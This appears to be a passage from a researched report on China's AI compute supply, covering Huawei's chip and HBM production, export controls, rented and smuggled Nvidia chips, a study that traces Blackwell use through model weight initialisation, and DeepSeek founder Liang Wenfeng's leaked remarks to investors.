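The Ascend 910C, Huawei's flagship of 2025, combined two pieces, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the 950, uses two of about 400 square millimetres. SMIC does not publish its real defect rate, but with an illustrative rate (D) of 0.2, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Smaller dies mean more working chips, but each chip can do less, and by Huawei's own specifications the 950 has less processing power than the 910C.

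McGuire reads that step backwards as a sign that SMIC is struggling. He suspects that TSMC made most or all of the 910C dies, since it had illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get acceptable yields from SMIC. Both could be right, in which case the 910C made Chinese manufacturing look better than it was.

### The memory shortage

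A processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The US government banned its sale to China in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

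The main Chinese substitute comes from CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the type in the H200, to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of these chips work, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and in tests they performed more like the previous generation. But CXMT has enough money to fix its yields. It made a profit of about $20 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and is building new factories, including a plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM.

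Huawei's current product range reflects the shortage. To run a model, a chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's weights from memory for each piece. Huawei sells one version of its chip, the 950PR, for the prompt and another, the 950DT, for the answer. Epoch AI infers from a photograph and the specifications that the 950PR uses a slower, cheaper memory that CXMT can already make in quantity, which leaves the scarce HBM for the 950DT. Tom's Hardware, however, describes the 950PR's memory as HBM. Huawei says the memory is its own design but does not say who makes it.

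### Linking many weak chips

Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72 chips. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins 8,192. On paper, it has about 17 times the computing power of a rack of Nvidia's B300s, but it uses about 114 times as many chips.

How much of the SuperPoD's capacity a developer can use depends on its network. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. The SuperPoD instead arranges its chips in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data travelling to the far end pass through several shared links that may be congested. This arrangement suits some work. Many current models consist of many small specialist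 parts, only a few of which handle any given word, so engineers can spread the parts over many chips that exchange very short messages. Training requires more traffic among all the chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the full system would handle it.

Huawei's software is also less mature. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips as of September 2026, but relied more on domestic chips to run the finished models. Using Ascend chips to serve customers could help these laboratories by freeing Nvidia chips for training, but this means Huawei's output relieves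 the training shortage only indirectly.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates made in 2025 of China's AI chip output that year turned out far too low. McGuire cites the US Commerce Department, which expected 200,000 chips from all of China, and people familiar with Huawei's plans, who spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. He used 400,000 as his main assumption and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that it shipped 812,000. McGuire's higher figure is now the accepted one, but much of the output relied on foreign dies and memory that Huawei cannot easily replace.

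For 2026 Epoch AI has a median estimate of 1.5 million, built up from the memory available:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or earlier smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The row for Chinese HBM is the most doubtful, because Tom's Hardware says no Chinese company can yet make it in volume. If CXMT delivered none, the total would fall by only 16%, but Huawei would lose three-quarters of its best chips. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, half of the year's estimated production, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei recently raised the price of that chip by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply.

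To compare output, analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's production is thus below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most. McGuire had reached about 4% for 2026 with his aggressive assumption. His argument still holds even though he underestimated Huawei's production, because Huawei's chips are so much weaker that making twice as many as he thought likely changes little. The two calculations are not fully independent, since both rely on the companies' published specifications and plans, and neither measures how the chips perform in use. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, though its specifications give it about 80% of the processing power.

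Both McGuire and Epoch AI also expect the gap to widen. McGuire forecasts that Huawei's share will fall to between 1% and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI says it could be around 1% in 2028, but this counts only chips with Chinese HBM, so it isn't comparable with the overall share of nearly 4%. On the same basis, the share in 2026 is about half a percent, so it would double by 2028. Huawei would then be making about a million H100-equivalents a year from domestic HBM alone, slightly more than in 2026 from all sources together. Any smuggled HBM and any chips with slower memory would add to that total.

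### The case for a faster catch-up

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is much more optimistic about Chinese chips. It expects China to end its foreign dependence in AI processors in 2027 or 2028, and in memory at about the same time. It calls processors the hardest part, because of the limits of SMIC's machines, but stresses how quickly revenue has grown. It puts Huawei's sales of AI processors at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. But Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in all of 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. That is an average of $3 billion a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with sales of $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. On Huawei's figures, revenue is growing by 60% a year, which is fast but slower than the market it is trying to catch.

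Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan makes a stronger argument, that comparing single chips misses the point because packaging, optical links and better software are narrowing the effective gap between whole systems. The Straits Times reports that Huawei now plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips. Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. McGuire had expected Huawei to need until the end of 2027 to beat the H200, so he may have been about nine months too pessimistic, provided Huawei can make the new chip in quantity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also concluded that Chinese hardware was catching up on paper, but that manufacturing and software held it back.

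But Nvidia is making the same improvements with better components. It is enlarging its packages and its linked systems, and in 2028 it plans to stack layers of processing silicon. Huawei has a similar technique, called LogicFolding, but will not use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. Better systems could make each Ascend chip more useful, perhaps much more, but the supply of memory would still limit how many Huawei can make.

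Epoch AI expects the total memory bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes with domestic HBM to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed for running models, so China may get noticeably better at serving users while remaining far behind in training.

Huawei can win a larger share of the Chinese market even while its customers have fewer chips to buy, so a large share is not evidence of catching up either. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects domestic chips to make up nearly 90% of AI chip sales in China in 2026, up from 45%, and their shipments to grow by more than 83%. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers shipped about 1.6 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025. Growth of 83% would bring them to about 3 million. If that were 90% of the market, total sales would be about 3.3 million chips, fewer than in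 2025. The two sources may define an AI chip differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China's memory industry expands its HBM capacity eighteenfold by 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is still only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. That would be a large recovery from today's 4%, but forecasts four years out have a poor record in this industry.

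### The ratio by country and by company

Nvidia sells all over the world and Huawei is only one of China's suppliers, so the ratio between the two companies does not show how the United States and China compare. Three estimates of China's share of world AI compute differ mainly in what they count.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives the lowest estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that uses customs records to trace where chips ended up. By that estimate, about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including the chips it makes itself, and 72% has gone to the United States. The highest estimate, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does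 China Have?*, also counts smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world's total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. At the top of that range, China would have almost a quarter. This broadest definition is the most relevant to makers of open models, because a model trained on rented chips is just as good as one trained on owned chips.

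The ratio is larger between individual developers. Anthropic's tenfold lead over MiniMax and Zhipu combined is more than twentyfold over their average, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's lead is even larger. Alibaba has far more chips than MiniMax or Zhipu, but the biggest Chinese sites are also small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

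Lower revenue explains part of China's chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies have about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs projects that they will invest nine times as much by 2027. McGuire blames the low Chinese spending mainly on the lack of chips to buy. The price of H200 servers has tripled, which supports his view because it shows that Chinese buyers would spend more if they could. Still, with a tenth of the revenue, Chinese companies could not keep buying on the American scale for long.

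The ratio is probably growing, though not dramatically. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If all of Huawei's 800,000 chips of 2025 had been 910Cs, they would have equaled about 640,000 H100s, and its output would have grown by only about 40% in 2026. If many were weaker models, its output grew faster, but probably not as fast as the world's. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year. In April, Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap had held steady, although even then the gap in compute per training run had grown modestly. The evidence since then points toward a wider gap, because imports are blocked and American construction is still accelerating.

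### How long a control takes to show

Export controls work slowly at first because companies stock up before a rule takes effect. The October 2022 rule left Nvidia a year to sell the H800. The December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will reduce Huawei's output only when the stockpile is gone, about two years later. After that the delays are shorter. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip. Installing the chips takes more time, and a large training run may take another three months. An HBM shortage that begins at the end of 2026 would therefore affect published models in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

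Once the supply of new chips does fall, a country's share of the total follows quickly, because the world's stock is growing so fast that old chips soon count for little. Suppose a country has a share s of the world's compute and receives a share f of the new chips, while the world's stock grows by a factor g in a year. Ignoring worn-out chips, its share a year later is

s′ = (s + f(g − 1)) / g.

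If a country has 10% of all AI chips and gets 4% of the new ones each year, while the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year, its share falls to 6.4% after one year and 5.0% after two, even though its own stock roughly triples over the two years. The 4% is only an illustration, based on the ratio of Huawei to Nvidia, and rented or smuggled chips would raise it.

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek trained their 2026 models largely on chips they received before the stockpiles ran down and before Beijing held up the H200s. The short lags that year are therefore weak evidence of how Chinese developers will do with the ratio now emerging.

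## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Licensed imports and Huawei's chips account for only part of the compute that Chinese developers use. Smugglers bring American chips into China, and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have bought chips and installed them outside China. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, so an engineer in Beijing can train a model on machines in Malaysia and download the weights. The law treats these routes differently, and in 2026 the US government tightened its rules on subsidiaries and renting.

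### How much compute each route supplies

Smuggling is the clearest breach of American law and the hardest route to measure, since smugglers hide who the buyer is. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*, citing TechCrunch, reports Epoch AI's calculation that about 2 million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that concealed the final recipient. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate that all of China's compute, including rented chips, equals 2.8 million H100s, because 2 million chips as powerful as H100s would make up most of it. Many of the smuggled chips may have been weaker models, or one of the estimates may be badly wrong. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected smuggled chips to supply only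 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

The evidence on subsidiaries is even weaker. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relies on a single South China Morning Post source, who put the purchases in the hundreds of thousands. The figure refers to servers in the article's text but to chips in its headline. Chips are more believable, because a server often holds eight of them, so hundreds of thousands of servers could mean millions of chips.

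Renting is probably the largest route. In a forecast made before the new rules, the Institute for Progress expected renting to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. In October 2026 news reports said that Tencent had rented 100,000 chips from the American cloud company Oracle, but Oracle dropped the deal in November, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. Malaysia is a centre of this business. Epoch AI estimates that about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips entered the country in 2024 and 2025, though some of them surely serve customers with no link to China.

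Adding these numbers together could count some chips twice, because the routes overlap. A chip shipped to Malaysia may be owned by a Chinese subsidiary, rented to a Chinese customer or smuggled into China. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation by the American and Singaporean governments, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which. According to UA.News, Bloomberg reported that a company linked to a Megaspeed executive may have helped smuggle banned Nvidia chips to a data centre in Shanghai. The allegation remains unproven, and Nvidia says that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia representatives have inspected them. An inspection can confirm that chips are in a building, but it can't easily show who is using them remotely or whether other chips went elsewhere.

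### Traces of Blackwell in published weights

*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, released on 12 November 2026, provided much more direct evidence. Its author, Will DePue, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group. In the published weights of six Chinese models, he found numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Nobody has reported an American licence to export Blackwell chips to China.

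The method depends on how a model begins. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers. A single starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. PyTorch, the most common software for this work, divides the job among parallel workers on the chip, called threads. If N threads share the job, thread k fills the positions

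k, k + N, k + 2N, k + 3N, …

Kasanmascheff repeats a small example of DePue's in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

The number of threads, N, depends on how many processors the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each processor runs 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. N is about 270,000 on a Hopper chip and 303,000 or 311,000 on a Blackwell chip, and the same seed produces a different arrangement of weights for each value of N.

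Training alters most of these starting values beyond recognition. But a model has a row of weights for every word or symbol in its vocabulary. Some symbols never occur in the training text, so their rows can keep the original numbers. Other weights keep a weaker statistical resemblance to their starting values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for those that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested the results on weights he had kept out of the search.

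With so many attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. The highest of n independent random scores is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, or 7.7 for 6 trillion scores. DePue puts the best accidental match at about 8. His strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations, and the weakest individual test he reports reached 20, so chance does not plausibly explain the results.

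DePue also ran the process on real chips. DeepSeek had used the same seed for its V3 model of December 2024 and for V4-Flash, which makes the two easier to compare. A Hopper H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that he tested in V3, and a Blackwell B300 could not. For V4-Flash, the result was the reverse. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit, another 16 correlated strongly, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. The match disappeared when he changed the seed by one. A rented GB200 also reproduced all 13 surviving rows that he tested in Kimi K3.

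In a further check on 24 models whose developers had said publicly what hardware they used, the method agreed with the developer every time. One of the models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report names the GB200 and whose weights show 152 processors.

The table lists the six models that match Blackwell, with Unemployment Labs' estimates of how many chips each training run needed. Ant Group, which makes Ling, is a Chinese payments company.

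| Model | Released | Matching chips | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
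| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | No estimate | No estimate |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training. Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper, including MiniMax's M2.7, released in April, and Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash, released in August. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, combines weights from the Hopper period with a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

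The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun also match Hopper. That doesn't prove these companies obeyed the export rules, because the H800, which was once legal to export, leaves the same pattern as the banned H100.

### What the traces leave open

DePue acknowledges that the weights do not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company that rented a GB200 in Malaysia would leave the same traces as one that bought smuggled chips in Shenzhen.

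The weights also don't prove that the same chips created the starting values and did the training. A developer could create those values on one machine and train on another, though this would be unusual, since the training job normally creates them as its first step.

One alternative explanation is that the models used AMD's MI300X instead of Nvidia chips. The MI300X has 304 processors, and DePue reproduced the Blackwell layout by switching off all but 148 or 152 of them. He ruled out this explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using finer numerical details, and he considers it very unlikely for the other five models. American rules also restrict the MI300X, so China cannot freely import it either.

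The chip counts are much weaker than the identification of the chips. DePue assumed that Blackwell did the training and estimated the number of chips as

n = 6PD / (0.35 × F × T),

where P is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, D the number of pieces in its training data, F the chip's peak speed and T the length of the run. The factor 0.35 is the share of peak speed that he assumed the developers achieved. For most models he set T at two to three months. The formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. Still, one success with a known case does not fix the unknown inputs for the others, and the authors say they are not confident in these estimates, as The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports. Different numbers are in circulation as well. A Russian news article, *В китайских ИИ-моделях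 нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both are above the best estimates in the table but well within its ranges.

Outsiders have only partly confirmed DePue's results. He says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked them independently, but he doesn't name the researchers, and both companies compete with the developers concerned. He has published his code. By mid-November the public files covered five sets of weights, without DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. No one has published a detailed rebuttal. The findings fit what American officials had already alleged. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, cited intelligence that Moonshot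 had used banned Nvidia chips. Anyone can download the weights and rent a B300, so an error in the central result should be fairly easy to expose.

### Chinese-owned buyers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, sets the rules on subsidiaries. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located.

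In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licensing system. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, and exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) calls this an ambiguity, while Tom's Hardware describes a loophole through which subsidiaries bought chips legally.

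BIS wrote in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the requirement had remained in force throughout. Its rule of 15 January gives that view some support, because it already set a presumption of refusal for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad (Federal Register, 2026). A subsidiary that bought chips after that date has a weaker excuse than one that bought them in the summer of 2025.

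In the guidance, BIS told data centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing chips already in place "until further notice", provided they otherwise followed the rules. Subsidiaries could therefore lose the ability to buy more chips but keep the capacity they already had.

### The November rule on renting

For years BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they were not allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later.

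Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this measure from a chip's peak arithmetic speed and the length of the numbers it processes. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work, so a company cannot stay below the limit by splitting a large training run between two linked sites.

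That limit is low compared with the training runs in DePue's table. Even the smallest, MiniMax-M3, needed more than 334 chips by his best estimate. A developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected companies and use them for experiments or serving customers, but would struggle to train one large model that way.

Suppliers must now find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), operators that already provide Chinese companies with this much compute have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. That gives them until 17 February 2027. BIS will decide each application individually.

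The rule also addresses smuggling by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a similar requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved companies. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

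The text leaves some access open. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never left the country. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. An operator could abuse that exemption by describing a training cluster as a recommender system, but it would be making a false claim to BIS.

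The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. A data centre operator challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS's support for the bill suggests it did not already have this authority.

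### Tencent's reaction and Beijing's

Tencent gave the most specific account of the damage. Two days after the announcement, its president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably slow development of the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that he told analysts it "sets everyone back in China". Tencent expected little effect on its cloud revenue, because its cloud business mostly runs finished models, which domestic chips can do. Lau also thought the rule would speed up Chinese chip development.

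Tencent had reason to reassure investors, so its admission about training deserves more weight than its optimism about revenue. The newest Tencent models that DePue could read match Hopper. Evidently, a developer can depend on rented chips even when its published weights contain no trace of Blackwell. It may rent Hopper chips, or use the rented ones for experiments and for models it has not yet published.

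Investors expected other developers to suffer as well. The day after the announcement, MiniMax's shares fell by as much as 6.5% and Z.ai's by 6.8%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by up to 9%.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that the trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027. Beijing could use its rare earths as leverage, as it did over the H20 chip in 2025, and Washington could trade this rule away as well.

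### What leaked compute does to the forecast

The short lags of 2026 are weak evidence of how much export controls would slow Chinese developers if the United States enforced them. Based on DePue's findings, the developers of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, among the year's strongest open models, probably trained them on chips that the controls were supposed to block.

Even so, enforcement might not have a large effect. The best evidence is Zhipu's GLM models, which match the older Hopper chips in DePue's analysis but trailed the closed frontier by only about four to seven months in hacking. Unless Zhipu had other help that can't be seen in the weights, a developer could stay fairly close to the frontier in 2026 with Hopper chips. That may become harder as American developers install more Blackwell chips and move on to Rubin.

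The Institute for Progress forecast gives a rough idea of what is at stake. If rented chips make up a share r of China's compute and enforcement removes a fraction e of them without replacement, the compute ratio between American and Chinese developers grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − re).

If r, the rented share, is one-third, losing half of the rented chips would raise a tenfold ratio to twelvefold, and losing all of them would raise it to fifteenfold. If the smuggled 7% disappeared too, the ratio would be about seventeenfold. These are national averages, and the effect on training could be larger, because Chinese companies can move the running of finished models to domestic chips more easily than training. The effect could also be smaller if Beijing released the H200s it is holding up in Hong Kong.

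Complete enforcement is unlikely in any case. DePue estimates that the five training runs used roughly 6,600 to 9,300 Blackwell chips in total, about 3% of the number of Nvidia chips that entered Malaysia in two years. Developers need many more chips for experiments, but even a small number that evade the controls could be enough for the final training run of a strong model.

Any effect will also take time to appear. Existing rentals can continue until at least February 2027, and training and testing a large model takes several more months, so the first open models developed entirely without this compute are unlikely to appear before the middle of 2027. DePue's method could show whether training for those models still began on Blackwell chips, but only if their developers leave the traces in place. Developers now know about these traces and could remove the clearest evidence by overwriting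 the unused rows before publication.

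## What DeepSeek and other Chinese developers say

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that he had no short-term plans to raise capital. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was paying for everything. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese laboratories, which had fewer chips than the best foreign ones, also needed four times as much compute to get the same result. He thought weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

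By 2026 Liang had changed his mind about raising money. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in late May, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan, and the other investors included Tencent and a national AI investment fund. On 20 May, shortly before the round closed, he talked to investors for almost four hours. A transcript that leaked in July is the most detailed account available of how a leading Chinese developer sees the chip shortage.

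### How far to trust the transcript

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text when the first reports appeared. According to an editor's note in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI then tidied it up, so names and numbers may be wrong. The editors had not heard the recording. However, an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026).

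The gist is therefore probably right, but any single number could have been misheard. A number is more credible if it fits the others in the transcript or outsiders' measurements.

### The compute claims

Liang told the investors that every difference between China and the United States, whether in talent, models or applications, could be attributed to compute. He included talent because researchers with few chips run few experiments and so learn less. DeepSeek builds the largest model its chips can train, though it does not believe that size is sufficient.

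Liang said DeepSeek itself had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. (The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's page gives this as the figure for all of China, which is plainly a mistake, since ChinaTalk's estimate for the country is 2.8 million.) The number is surprisingly low even for DeepSeek alone. ChinaTalk quoted a 2024 guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Hopper chips through High-Flyer. Patel may have been wrong, or Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips or chips that DeepSeek rents.

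Liang's best-known claim is that DeepSeek gets its results with about a twentieth of the compute its American rivals use. If he meant total chips, each rival would have only 400,000 H-series equivalents. That seems too few for a leading American laboratory in 2026, when Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter. The claim is more believable if he was comparing training runs, since Luong's figures for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max differ by a factor of 33.

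The one-twentieth figure also overstates DeepSeek's ingenuity, because Liang was comparing results one or two years apart. A developer that matches a result later can use methods others have invented in the meantime. If methods everywhere became about 4.5 times as efficient each year, a two-year delay would account for the entire twentyfold saving, while a one-year delay would leave much of it to DeepSeek's credit.

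### What one frontier model would need

Liang said the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters used for each piece of text. He said training a model that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting any research, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford it even if it spent all the new money.

The figure of 800 billion active parameters is a guess, since American companies do not publish such figures, but the number of chips can be checked roughly. Under the formula that Unemployment Labs used, the number of chips needed for a training run of a given length is proportional to active parameters times training data. The group's best estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about 50 billion active parameters, was 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. A model with sixteen times as many active parameters would need 32,000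 to 40,000 chips with the same data, and 50,000 with between a quarter and a half more data. The agreement is good, but some of it may be luck because the range around the V4-Pro estimate is wide.

Liang's remark about money makes sense only at Chinese prices. Fifty billion yuan for 50,000 chips is a million yuan each, or about $148,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 for the B300. But by October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 750,000 yuan for the older H200, so a million yuan or more for a smuggled GB300, including its share of the networking and the building, is plausible. DeepSeek could probably have bought the chips at American prices, so part of its apparent shortage of money is the added cost of getting around the export controls.

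Other remarks in the transcript also suggest that DeepSeek's problem is the supply of chips. Liang wanted to spend all the new capital on chips, preferably within six months, and was willing to pay a premium. But he didn't expect to manage it, and said his purchasing department would be doing extremely well if it spent 20 billion yuan in 2026. He told the investors, much as he had said in 2024, that DeepSeek was not short of money. However, he attributed the compute gap to lower Chinese investment as well as the purchase restrictions.

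### Huawei's part

DeepSeek works closely with Huawei, which had allocated it 16,000 units of the 950 chip. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸國產AI晶片落後美兩年 DeepSeek梁文鋒：卡在產能不夠*, Liang estimated that these equal about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, too few for a next-generation model but enough to help Huawei get its software working. The big internet companies were getting roughly ten times as many.

The valuation depends on his assumption that four Huawei 950s are equivalent to one GB300. Based on Epoch AI's prices and per-dollar comparison, Nvidia's B300 can on paper do nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the 950DT and has about twice the memory bandwidth. Four to one is a sensible middle value for a mix of workloads, but it probably overrates Huawei's chips for training, where arithmetic matters more.

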